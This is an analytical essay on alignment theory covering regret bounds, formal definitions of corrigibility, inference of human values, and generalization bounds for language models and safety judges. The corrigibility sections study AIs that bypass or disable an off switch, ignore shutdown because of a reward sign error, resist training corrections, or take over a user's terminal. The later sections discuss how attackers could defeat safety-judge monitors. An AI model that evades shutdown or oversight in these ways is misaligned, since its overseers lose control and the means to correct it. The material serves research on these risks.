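The thesis and the 2026 paper both cover only separate decisions. Appel and Kosoy also cover planning, but only within episodes of fixed length. Their learner chooses a policy for each episode in a Markov decision process with S states and A actions. Each hypothesis gives a set of possible probabilities for what happens next, so it can include inequalities. Over T episodes of H steps, with the reward scaled so that the guaranteed value of an episode is at most 1, regret is of order

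√(H² × S³ × A × T),

ignoring logarithms. An earlier bound for a similar setting grew as T^(2/3).

With 10 steps, 100 states and 5 actions, the new bound is still vacuous until the learner has completed about 500 million episodes, even if the unstated constant is 1. Appel and Kosoy also prove a broader result about which classes a learner can learn, meaning that regret grows more slowly than T raised to some fixed power below 1. They acknowledge that their upper and lower bounds do not match.

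None of these theorems handles the irreversible mistakes of the two-button example, because every episode restarts from the same state. The new definition of regret can even hide such mistakes. Suppose the traffic controller annoys drivers so much on the first day that they adopt the worst division of trips forever. The comparator's value already assumes the worst division, so the controller incurs no extra regret for provoking it. The guarantee protects the user against results below a certain level, but it doesn't penalize the learner for making people behave worse than they otherwise would have.

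### When the guaranteed value is low

In the extreme case, the true hypothesis allows everything and no policy guarantees any reward, so every learner has a regret of zero or less. The earlier limit on catastrophe, p ≤ 1 − V + e, still holds if V is the guaranteed value, but it is also weak when V is low.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a less extreme example. Infra-Bayesianism is Kosoy's wider theory of agents that reason with sets of environments. In each round, the agent chooses between machine A, which pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and machine B, which pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent knows nothing about how these probabilities are chosen within their ranges, so it always plays B, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per round.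 If A pays with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.4 in every round, the agent earns on average 3,000 less over 10,000 rounds than it would by playing A, yet its regret by the new definition is zero. Aryal and colleagues consider this behaviour correct, since an opponent could be making A look attractive only until the agent switches.

They also measured how much reward caution loses in an experiment, using ordinary regret against the best policy for the true world. One machine paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in "risky" worlds the better-paying machine also occasionally took 1,000 from the player. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky and prepared for the worse case. When 99% of worlds were safe, its median regret was 39.6, the expected loss from 99 pulls of the lower-paying machine. A Bayesian agent with an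 accurate prior had a median regret of 0.4.

When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6 and suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs. A Bayesian agent that put the chance of a risky world at 1% had a median regret of 609.6 and suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs. But a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. The experiment is good evidence that caution helps when a prior may be badly wrong, but it doesn't test missing hypotheses, because even the inaccurate prior gave the true world some probability.

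Appel and Kosoy answer the charge that such learners are too cautious by pointing out that several hypotheses can be true at once, and a learner with low regret on the whole class must do about as well as the highest guaranteed value among the true ones. The agent that ignored A's success had only one hypothesis, the two ranges of probability. Suppose the class for the two machines also includes the hypothesis that A always pays with probability 0.7. If this is true, a low-regret learner has to earn nearly 0.7 per round. If A stops paying, the learner rejects the hypothesis and returns to B after a limited loss. In the bits example, adding the hypothesis that the bits alternate raises the guarantee for that sequence from 500 to 1,000.

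This is a good answer as long as the class contains the more specific hypothesis. Adding hypotheses need not require much more data, since the estimation error in Appel and Kosoy's bound for finite classes grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. If the specific hypothesis is missing, the learner still has the lower guarantee from any broader hypothesis that is true, whereas an ordinary Bayesian learner may have no guarantee.

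At least one hypothesis must still be true, and it must be fairly specific about people for the guarantee to be useful. In the earlier example of the robot that finds papers on a desk, suppose the only true hypothesis in the robot's class allows the user's answers to be false. Then no policy guarantees a value above 0.5, and a robot that tosses a coin can meet the regret bound. To get a useful guarantee, the designers have to supply a more specific true hypothesis, such as that the user answers truthfully.

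## Whether a mathematical definition captures what was meant

Suppose the designers of the cleaning robot find a true and specific hypothesis about its user, and a theorist proves that the robot's regret is small. The designers then know that the robot does well by the utility function in the proof, but not whether that function represents what the user values. No theorem can establish this, because a proof connects one precise statement to another, and people have not yet stated precisely what they mean by "values" or "accepting correction".

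People can still test a definition, and mathematics helps with several of the tests:

1. Could a system satisfy the definition and still do harm?
2. Could a plainly good system fail it?
3. Can any algorithm satisfy it?
4. Does a system that nearly satisfies it bring nearly the full benefit?
5. Do definitions that people reached independently agree?

The flaws in some definitions appear early. The password environment shows that no learner can satisfy the natural-looking regret requirement, and an agent that seizes control of its own observations scores well on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

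### Encryption and fairness

In 1949 Claude Shannon defined perfect secrecy, which requires that an encrypted text reveal nothing about the message, even to an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power. Public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message, cannot meet that standard. In the early 1980s Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a definition for eavesdroppers with limited computing power, called semantic security. It requires that seeing the encrypted text give such an eavesdropper almost no help in working out anything about the message. Another definition describes a game in which an attacker picks two messages, receives an encryption of one of them and guesses which it was. The encryption is secure if no attacker with limited computing power can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. Goldwasser and Micali proved that any method that meets this second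 definition is semantically secure, and later researchers proved the converse.

Surprisingly, the definition also rules out every public-key method that always turns the same message into the same text, because the attacker can encrypt both candidates and compare. This weakness is real, since an eavesdropper who knows that a message is either "buy" or "sell" can read it this way. Methods that add randomness can satisfy the definition, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute.

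Mathematical definitions of fairness in prediction can conflict. Suppose a court uses a program to flag people who are likely to reoffend. In group A, 500 of 1,000 people will reoffend, and in group B, 200 of 1,000 will. In both groups, the program flags 80% of those who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. By these two measures, it treats the groups alike, but it wrongly flags 20% of the people in A who will not reoffend (100 of 500) and only 5% of those in B (40 of 800). Alexandra Chouldechova and, independently, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no method of prediction can avoid conflicts of this kind unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

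Each of these standards of fairness is plausible, and nobody could have told from one alone that it would conflict with the others. When definitions turn out to be equivalent, as those of secure encryption did, that is good evidence that people had a single idea in mind. The evidence isn't conclusive, because equivalent definitions can leave out the same thing. Both definitions of secure encryption assumed an attacker who only listens, and cryptographers later wrote stronger ones for attackers who can also get other messages decrypted.

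### The off-switch game

Researchers have formalized corrigibility, the property of not resisting correction or shutdown, in several ways, which makes it a good subject for these tests.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an AI that aims to help a person would let her switch it off, even if nobody required it to. In the game, a robot can take an action immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to maximize the human's utility but is unsure what that utility is.

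Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows the value of the action and chooses rationally, waiting for her decision is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, because she stops the action whenever it is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. In this example, a robot that acts at once has a regret of 7 − 1 = 6, so a regret bound below 6 rules out a robot that always ignores the switch.

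The result depends on how well the human's decisions match her interests. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, and the robot waits only if e is below about 46%. If the robot is instead 99% sure that the action is worth 10, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e. The robot then bypasses her if she makes mistakes more than about 2% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

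Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a good robot should sometimes bypass the human. Their example is a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. A definition that required deference to whoever is in the car would exclude a plainly good system.

"The Off-Switch Game" considers making the robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies. This strengthens its incentive to wait for the human's decision but makes it less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from. The game is also limited because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about her utility. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, gather more information, and then decide for itself.

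### When the AI's model is wrong

An off switch is most valuable when the designers have made a mistake, but the theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's utility are right. Suppose the robot in the example wrongly rules out that the action could be harmful. It then expects 10 from acting and 10 × (1 − e) from waiting, so it bypasses the human if it thinks there is any chance that she will err.

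Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built a similar example around a programming error. An AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the human's preferences. The human knows the risky action's value and can advise the AI. In 10% of cases, the AI's reward function contains a sign error, so that it counts the −50 as 54. The faulty AI then takes the risky action whatever she advises. The result is −50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5, while the other cases add at most 1.9. The human therefore expects a loss whatever she does. A shutdown command does not help, because the faulty AI has no reason to obey it.

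Carey then tried several repairs. If the designers hard-wire the AI to obey the command, the human can ask for the safe action and shut down any AI that disobeys, which brings 0.9 on average. But if a faulty AI can bypass the point where she could shut it down, the loss returns. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correct AI shut down, so it does nothing useful. If the AI instead gets exactly the reward it would have expected without the shutdown, it accepts shutdown when avoiding the switch would leave it slightly worse off, but avoids the switch when it can gain a little by doing so, for example by reusing the switch's parts.

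Deference in the off-switch game therefore does badly on the fourth test, since a single wrong sign can remove it completely. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small module that designers can verify, rather than on the whole prior and reward function. This is compatible with Kosoy's point that designers must assume some part of the AI is sound, but Carey wants to rely on a much smaller part.

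### When the AI knows something the human does not

The human in the off-switch game knows everything relevant to her decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In one of their examples, a user wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer has version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works on one of the versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

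| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an overall average of 1. They do better if the AI runs code for version 1.0 without asking and waits only when it has code for version 2.0, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 1.75. So even though the user is perfectly rational and the AI has the same interests as she does, the best AI acts without asking her half of the time.

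An AI that always waited would have a regret of 0.75, so a regret bound below that rules out an AI that always respects the switch. In the original game, a regret bound could rule out an AI that ignores the switch. Anyone who wants an AI that always defers has to require that behavior separately.

In this example, communication would solve the problem. If the AI could tell the user which code it has, she could decide alone, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make every decision without loss. Less intuitively, giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer *less*, and so can allowing limited communication. This matters for very capable systems, which may know far more than they could explain.

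### Rewarding deference directly

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference part of the AI's goal. The design is meant to satisfy five criteria that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. Under these criteria, a corrigible agent should shut down when asked, do nothing to prevent people from asking, and not seek its own shutdown. Any successors it builds should also accept shutdown. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

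Nayebi argues that an agent that maximizes a single ordinary reward cannot satisfy all five in every environment where it could switch itself off, replace its reward with a higher one, or collect reward from a catastrophe. The proposed agent instead has five utility functions. In the simplest, one-round version, the first gives the agent +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off. The others reward it for keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last of all, doing its task. Waiting is weighted so heavily that the other rewards cannot outweigh it, so the best policy is to wait whenever possible.

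These five functions still add up to a single number. The assistant defers because its designers reward deference, whereas the robot in the off-switch game defers because deferring helps the human. Nayebi's approach has the advantage that deference no longer depends on how competent or well informed the AI believes the human to be, but the disadvantage that the assistant would also defer to the toddler.

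Such an assistant can satisfy the corrigibility criteria and still do harm, for example if its proposals are bad on average and the user approves all of them. Conversely, the AI that deletes files without asking is beneficial but not corrigible. Nayebi proves that neither property implies the other. To guarantee both, the proof also assumes that shutting down is harmless on average and that the human always shuts the assistant down when she has reason to expect this to be better. It measures human benefit by the same task utility that the assistant maximizes, so if the designers chose the wrong utility function, the theorem guarantees benefit only as measured by that function.

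The definition of truthfulness has a similar gap. An assistant counts as truthful if every sentence it says is true, so one that says nothing counts as truthful, and so does one that selects true sentences to give a false impression.

Nayebi also considers an assistant that satisfies the definition only approximately. In the one-round version, the probability of a failure such as lying or bypassing the human is at most

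C × (planning error + 4 × model error),

where C is smaller if the gaps between the weights are larger. With a task utility between −1 and 1 and weights of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 1, C can be as low as 1, and two errors of 0.01 then allow a failure rate of at most 5%. But the model error is the *largest* error in the learned utility over all possible histories. As the example of the 10,000 plans showed, a small average error in training does not guarantee this. Nayebi's guarantee for longer interactions assumes a small mean-squared error, which is an average, and Nayebi says that the remaining challenge is whether the training data cover enough situations and the system generalizes from them.

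Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, defines correction as authorized parties changing an agent's goals, not as someone pressing a switch. Holtman constructs a safety layer for utility-maximizing agents and proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile" universes. In a hostile universe, outside forces might be strong enough to break it.

These definitions conflict even in the car example. An ideal robot in the off-switch game would override the toddler, Nayebi's assistant would wait for permission, and Holtman's agent would accept new goals only if the toddler were an authorized party. So corrigibility currently looks more like fairness than like encryption. The word covers at least two aims, keeping people in control and producing good results for them, and designers may have to trade some of one for the other.

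### Whether behaviour reveals what people value

Human values are harder to define than deference, because people often fail to act on their values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees the behaviour but not the reward function or the planner.

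Suppose a man eats a bar of chocolate every evening. He may like chocolate and be good at getting what he likes. He may have no preferences and simply behave this way. Or he may hate chocolate, with a planner that always picks the worst option by his own standards. All three explanations fit his behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict what he would do in every situation, so more observation doesn't help. Any reward function is compatible with his behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Whatever an AI does on his behalf, some compatible reward function gives it at least half of the worst possible regret.

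Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, as scientists normally do when faced with such a problem, fails here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Turning "likes chocolate and plans well" into "hates chocolate and plans perversely" takes little more than two minus signs, so the two programs have nearly the same length. The explanation without any preferences may be even shorter than the true one, because it only has to reproduce the behaviour, while a realistic account also has to separate the person's preferences from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs normative assumptions that it cannot get from observation alone, for instance about which behaviour counts as a mistake. They think people share many such assumptions, since people often agree about when somebody is being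 irrational.

Some ambiguity about a person's goal remains even if the observer knows that the person is rational. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers an action that is optimal for two different goals. Suppose it is the only optimal action for the first goal and one of two for the second, and the person chooses among optimal actions with equal probability. An observer who starts with equal confidence in the two goals becomes only two-thirds confident in the first after seeing this action. If the two goals have the same optimal actions, seeing the action doesn't help the observer tell them apart. The paper links this limit to incorrigibility.

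Kosoy disputes Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she proposes to score each possible utility function by how exceptionally well the behaviour serves it, minus the length of the function's description in bits. The first term is n if a random policy, with simpler policies more likely, would serve the function as well with probability 2^(−n). Suppose the man's behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe. A function that rewards only this exact behaviour has a first term of about 1,000, but it also takes about 1,000 bits to describe, so it scores about zero. If a random policy would serve a 100-bit function as well as the man does with a probability of only 2^(−600), that function scores 600 − 100 = 500. The reversed function is just as short, but his behaviour serves it very badly, so its score is negative.

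This rules out the strange explanations, but only by assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want. That normative assumption is reasonable for most behaviour, though it could lead an AI to mistake a lifelong addiction for a preference. The mathematics is also unfinished. Kosoy conjectured that two utility functions must be equivalent in a certain local sense if an ideal agent's behaviour is optimal for both. She later noted that the conjecture is false as stated but that other versions might be true. For people, who are far from ideal, she expects any inference to be inexact, and the errors could cancel what an AI gains by pursuing the inferred values more effectively.

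Kosoy compares human values to the sun's centre of mass because she expects any remaining ambiguity about them to have little moral importance. Nobody rearranges the sun's matter to make two definitions of its centre differ as much as possible, but an AI that searches through many plans may do something similar. As in the example of the 10,000 plans, an AI that maximizes one definition of human values could choose the one plan that is bad under another definition.

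She has a better argument that people have values in some usable sense. Anyone who asks whether an AI is aligned, or which design to choose, already assumes there is something for it to be aligned with. People who learn that their behaviour is irrational also tend to change it, which suggests the irrationality is not part of what they want. This is a good reason to keep looking for a definition, but it does not show that different reasonable definitions would recommend nearly the same actions.

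### How to choose a definition

Kosoy judges definitions by a "quasiscientific" standard. Just as scientists prefer simple theories that fit the data, she thinks philosophers should prefer simple theories that fit intuition where it seems reliable, in situations that are simple, familiar or well studied. They should then apply a theory to new situations and see whether its answers become intuitive after some thought.

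Semantic security did well by this standard. It ruled out methods that always encrypt a message in the same way, and people could see why from the "buy" or "sell" example. Kosoy judges expected utility similarly. She counts coherence theorems, which derive it from a few natural assumptions about rational choice, as evidence that it is a useful model, not as proof. She gives more weight to the large body of theory built on it, including game theory and control theory.

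The standard is harder to apply to human values. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that simplicity alone can favour absurd explanations, so the judgement has to rest mostly on intuition. Kosoy acknowledges that intuitions differ between people, which makes agreement difficult. Intuition also supported several definitions of fairness that cannot all hold. Intuition is least reliable in unfamiliar situations, and a very capable AI would create many of them.

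John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, wants theorists to find formal concepts that stay correct under strong optimization, because a rough measure of what people want may work well until somebody optimizes for it, as with the learned reward model. He calls these concepts True Names. One of his examples is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Suppose a secret number is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a device leaks its square. The correlation between the secret and the leak is zero, but a leak of 0 reveals the secret completely. A designer who told an optimizer to minimize correlation might get this device. Mutual information would detect the leak, because it is zero only if the two quantities are independent.

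Mutual information is not the right concept for every kind of secrecy, though. In public-key encryption, the encrypted text and the public key together determine the message, so the mutual information is as high as it can be. Yet the message is safe by Goldwasser and Micali's definition, because no feasible computation can recover it. Theorists defining secrecy therefore need different concepts depending on how much computing power they think an attacker has. Wentworth's requirement is sensible, but theorists cannot use it to recognize when they have found the right concept for their purpose.

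Critics of the mathematical approach object that people may not need a formula. Neural networks learn to recognize cats even though nobody can define a cat mathematically. A language model has learned from a vast amount of writing how people use words such as "helpful" and "harmful", so a short instruction in ordinary language may specify an aim more accurately than any formula a theorist could write. Anthropic relies on this when it trains its models to follow written principles.

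Learned concepts have their own weaknesses. A network that learned to recognize cats from indoor photographs may fail on drone pictures, and someone who looks for a picture that fools it will usually find one. Further training with reinforcement learning can gradually change how a language model applies words. If a system becomes capable enough to interfere with its training before it has learned what people want, it may resist the corrections it still needs.

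A formula can refer to a person instead of describing the whole of human values, as the Hippocratic principle does when it relies on the user's own beliefs. Theorists then have to specify who the user is, which is also difficult. For example, the definition "whoever types at this terminal" would include an AI that took over the terminal.

A theorist could combine the two approaches by using a language model's judgments as the utility function and proving that another system has low regret as measured by those judgments. The theorem would cover the search for good plans, and the language model would determine which plans count as good. But the system would tend to choose plans that the language model overrates, as it would with any other learned reward model.

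## From theorems about idealized learners to claims about real systems

Even if theorists agree on a definition and prove that some learner satisfies it, the theorem may not apply to the program that developers run. The learner may need so much computing time that developers build something else. The bound may be too weak to rule out the outcomes people fear. The physical computer running the program may also affect the world in ways the proof leaves out.

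### Computing time

In Kosoy's approach, theorists first study what a learner could achieve with unlimited computing power. One such learner is the Bayes-optimal agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given its prior and everything it has observed. No agent has lower Bayesian regret, so any upper bound on another algorithm's Bayesian regret also holds for the Bayes-optimal agent.

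Calculating this agent's actions is much harder than defining them. With two actions and two observations possible at each step, looking 50 steps ahead means considering 4^50 histories, or about 10^30. Shortcuts exist for some environments, but Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that if the environment may contain traps, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard when the agent considers only a handful of simple hypotheses. A fast general method would therefore also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution. Some NP-hard problems have fast methods that come within a known factor of the best answer, and Kosoy suggests looking for a similar method for this problem.

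The next stage, which she calls weak feasibility, allows an algorithm's running time to grow polynomially with the number of hypotheses. Posterior sampling meets this condition if each hypothesis is easy to plan for, because the learner plans for only one hypothesis at a time and then updates the weights of all of them. A computer can do this for a thousand hypotheses, but each extra bit of description doubles the number. Going through all 2^100 hypotheses of 100 bits at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

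A strongly feasible algorithm runs in polynomial time even when it has to learn from the full hypothesis class. Theorists know how to do this for Markov decision processes with few states. If such a process has 10 states and 2 actions, and every transition probability is a whole percentage, the class contains more than 10^250 hypotheses. The learner can avoid listing them by counting how often each action in each state led to each possible next state, which takes only 200 counters, and then planning with the probabilities estimated from those counts.

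This method fails when there are many states. A world of 40 objects, each with two possible conditions, has about a trillion states. Kosoy adds that the priors for which theorists have feasible algorithms exclude irreversible actions, usually don't favour simple hypotheses, and can't express a sophisticated model of the world. She is looking for a prior without these defects, and thinks it plausible that the deep-learning methods behind current language models already learn as if they had one. If so, theorists could find the prior by studying those methods. She gives this work a lower priority because many academics already do it and a breakthrough could also make AI more capable.

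### Trained networks and the goals inside them

To connect her theory to trained networks, Kosoy claims that any reasonable reinforcement learner has vanishing Bayesian regret for some natural prior. The prior must be natural because many bad algorithms also do well under some specially chosen prior. For example, a player who always pulls machine A has zero regret under a prior that assigns probability 1 to A paying more. Developers can therefore learn little from the claim until someone describes the prior and shows that it suits the real world.

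Nobody has done this for deep reinforcement learning, although researchers have found a property of environments that predicts fairly well where it succeeds. Kosoy cites a partial result by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues, who showed that a three-layer network trained on a fixed set of data can learn anything a similar but smoother network could express. This result is still far from covering an agent whose actions change what it sees next.

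Byrnes objects that a learner able to invent concepts may develop goals of its own. His objection depends on a distinction between outer and inner alignment. An objective is outer aligned if a system that scores well on it does what people want. A system is inner aligned if the goals it pursues match its objective. Byrnes accepts that Kosoy's timeline protocol has an outer-aligned objective, but he doubts that a system capable enough to meet that objective would be inner aligned by default.

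Byrnes gives the example of a world where nobody has invented information entropy, a measure of how much information a message carries. An AI that never found the concept would make worse predictions about communication and computing. An AI could in principle start with every possible way of describing the world and use data to eliminate the useless ones, but he thinks this would never reach human ability in practice. He expects success only from a learner that notices unexplained patterns, decides to examine them, tries out ideas, and gets better at all this with practice.

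A regret proof for this learner would need a lemma showing that its goals stay aligned with the objective as its understanding grows. Byrnes argues that anyone who proved this lemma would already have solved the alignment problem, and that the regret bound would then add little.

Kosoy replied that he was confusing the requirement with the algorithm that meets it. A theorem may refer to a very large class of hypotheses, but the learner doesn't have to store them as a list. It could start with rough hypotheses and add detail. No one has to foresee the concepts it will find, just as AlphaGo's programmers did not foresee the strategies it used to beat the best human Go players. She also found his argument somewhat circular, because she could not see what the lemma could be other than another performance guarantee.

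Kosoy pointed to human brains and deep learning as evidence that provable learners of this kind exist. No algorithm can learn everything, so these learners must be good at some particular class of problems, and their generality suggests that the class has a simple description. Byrnes answered that nobody has a performance guarantee for the brain or for AlphaGo. Kosoy agreed but thought this showed only that the research remains to be done. Both are right about the evidence, because the success of brains shows that powerful learning is possible but not that anyone can prove a useful bound on it.

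Kosoy's 2018 essay gives an example of a regret bound that protects against a hostile agent without a theory of goals. A superintelligence somewhere else simulates an AI's surroundings so often that the AI thinks it is probably in a simulation. At a critical moment the simulation departs from reality in a way that makes a harmful action look best. An AI that delegates would notice that its hypotheses disagree about this moment and hand the decision to its advisor. When the advisor behaves as a person on Earth would, the AI rejects the simulation hypothesis.

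Kosoy acknowledges that the attack might still work if the hostile hypothesis became overwhelmingly more probable than the true one. An agent that discards every hypothesis with a probability below 1%, for instance, might already have discarded the true one. The example also concerns a hostile agent *described by* a hypothesis, whereas Byrnes worries about the process that generates hypotheses. Delegation does not obviously help if that process never generates the true one.

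Byrnes's objection shows that a regret bound cannot hold for a learner whose goals lead it to perform badly, but it doesn't settle whether the proof has to mention goals. Kosoy thinks a learner might acquire useful intermediate goals just by planning in layers, with slow changes at the top and fast ones below, and she sees no step in such a proof that would require a lemma about alignment. No one has yet proved a bound for a learner that invents concepts, so neither view has been tested.

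### How a bound becomes vacuous

For the networks that companies train today, the closest thing to a regret bound is a generalization bound, which limits how much worse a network does on new examples than on its training examples. A simple version holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

error on new examples ≤ training error + √((b × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

Here n is the number of training examples, and b is the number of bits needed to describe the trained network in a code chosen before anyone saw the data. The formula comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to all the networks that training could have produced. The more of them there are, the more likely one is to fit the training examples by luck, so networks with longer descriptions get a larger penalty. The formula requires the training examples and new examples to be drawn independently from the same distribution.

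A network with a million 16-bit parameters takes 16 million bits to describe. With 50,000 training examples, the penalty is about 10.5, so the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is at most 1,050%, which is true of every network, trained or not. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) likewise attributes standard error bounds above 100% to the huge number of parameters.

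Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017) showed that better algebra alone would not fix the problem. They randomly assigned one of ten labels to each image in a standard training set, then trained ordinary image-recognition networks on the relabeled images. The networks learned the labels perfectly. Since random labels contain no pattern, they could do no better than chance on new images, a 90% error rate. With the correct labels, the same kinds of network also fitted their training data perfectly but did well on new images. Any bound that depends only on the type of network and its training score must therefore allow for a 90% error rate in both cases.

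Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy (2017) avoided this by using information about the particular solution that training had found. Their method is a form of PAC-Bayes, which bounds the average error of networks drawn at random from a collection. If small changes to some of a network's parameters hardly affect its answers, a description of the network can give those parameters less precisely, which lowers the penalty. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that they searched for the collection with the smallest bound, using small networks that recognized handwritten digits. They guaranteed an error of at most about 16% to 22%, when the measured error was around 3%. The guarantee applied to networks drawn at random from the collection, not to the one that ordinary training had produced.

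### The newest bounds for language models

Sanae Lotfi and colleagues extended non-vacuous bounds to large language models in 2024 by compressing the models, which changes the system the theorem covers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* points out that their bound for Meta's LLaMA 2 applies to a version with only 2 bits per parameter and might be false for the original.

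These bounds limit how badly a model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Loss is usually measured in bits, and a loss of 10 bits means that the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1 in 2^10. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, the bound for GPT-2 Small is 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for guessing at random. Guessing gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 50,000, the bound guarantees an average of about 1 in 29,000, and the model's measured performance is about 1 in 165. The bound is barely non-vacuous. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, it rises to 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing.

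More recent work gets much tighter bounds by describing only what training changed. A developer who adapts an existing model can treat it as fixed, so its billions of parameters add nothing to the penalty. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) use this method for models that judge whether another model's responses are safe. They adapt one judge, which has 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, with a single 2-bit number per layer, or 64 bits in total. An earlier method also stored a separate 16-bit scale for each layer, which brought the total to 576 bits. Lamb, Torr and Rudner use one 16-bit scale for all layers, so the whole adaptation takes 80 bits.

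With 10,000 examples and a 5% chance that the bound fails, the simple formula gives a penalty of 5.4 percentage points for 80 bits. Lamb and colleagues use a tighter formula and bound both how often the judge is wrong and how accurate its stated probabilities are. Across five judge models and four sets of test data, their method gave the tightest bound in all 40 comparisons. The tightness of the bound depended more on the number of bits needed to describe the adaptation than on the size of the original model.

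A developer can also search for a better prompt without changing the model, but *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) explains that there are a great many possible prompts. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 312 bits to specify, so with 100 examples the penalty in the bound is above 100%. A prior that gives more weight to promising prompts shortens their descriptions, which can make the bound non-vacuous.

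Reinforcement learning has its own complication, because the model generates its answers at random and a bound has to cover this randomness too. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, handle it by treating the random numbers as part of the input. Their model has 4 billion parameters and learns from tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. They train it in three steps:

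1. They train a "teacher" with a standard method that adjusts many parameters.
2. They train a "student" to imitate the teacher while adjusting far fewer parameters.
3. They round the student's adjustments to one of five levels.

The penalty depends only on the student's final adjustments, so a wider search by the teacher doesn't weaken the bound. On four kinds of task, the guaranteed accuracy was 6–11% below the student's measured accuracy and 9–51% above that of the original model. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues used the standard method for the student too, the bounds for this model were vacuous. Developers who want the guarantee therefore have to deploy the student, which is somewhat weaker than the teacher. Nobody has shown that such extreme compression works for the much larger models that companies usually deploy.

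### Why these bounds don't establish safety

These results are progress since 2017, because a developer can now prove something informative about a model with billions of parameters. But a bound on next-token prediction has little to do with safety, because text contains plenty of lies and dangerous instructions, and predicting them accurately lowers the loss.

The bound for judges is closer to what people care about because it covers errors in recognizing unsafe responses, but it limits only the average error. If 1 response in 1,000 is dangerous, a judge that approves everything is wrong 0.1% of the time and satisfies a bound of 5%. To rule out such a judge, developers would need a separate bound on how often it misses dangerous responses, which would require many dangerous examples.

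Even a perfect test record doesn't rule out rare disasters. If a model makes no errors on 10,000 independent examples, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, it would make about 300 errors in a million actions, which is far too many if one error could be catastrophic, as in the situations with traps.

The most serious limit is the assumption that the examples resemble what the system will process in use. Lamb and colleagues require the monitored model, its instructions and the mix of prompts to stay the same. The sample can include attacks, but their kinds and proportions must match those that occur later, and attackers have every reason to change both. The original judge must also be independent of the sample. If its earlier training had included the same public test data, the proof would no longer apply.

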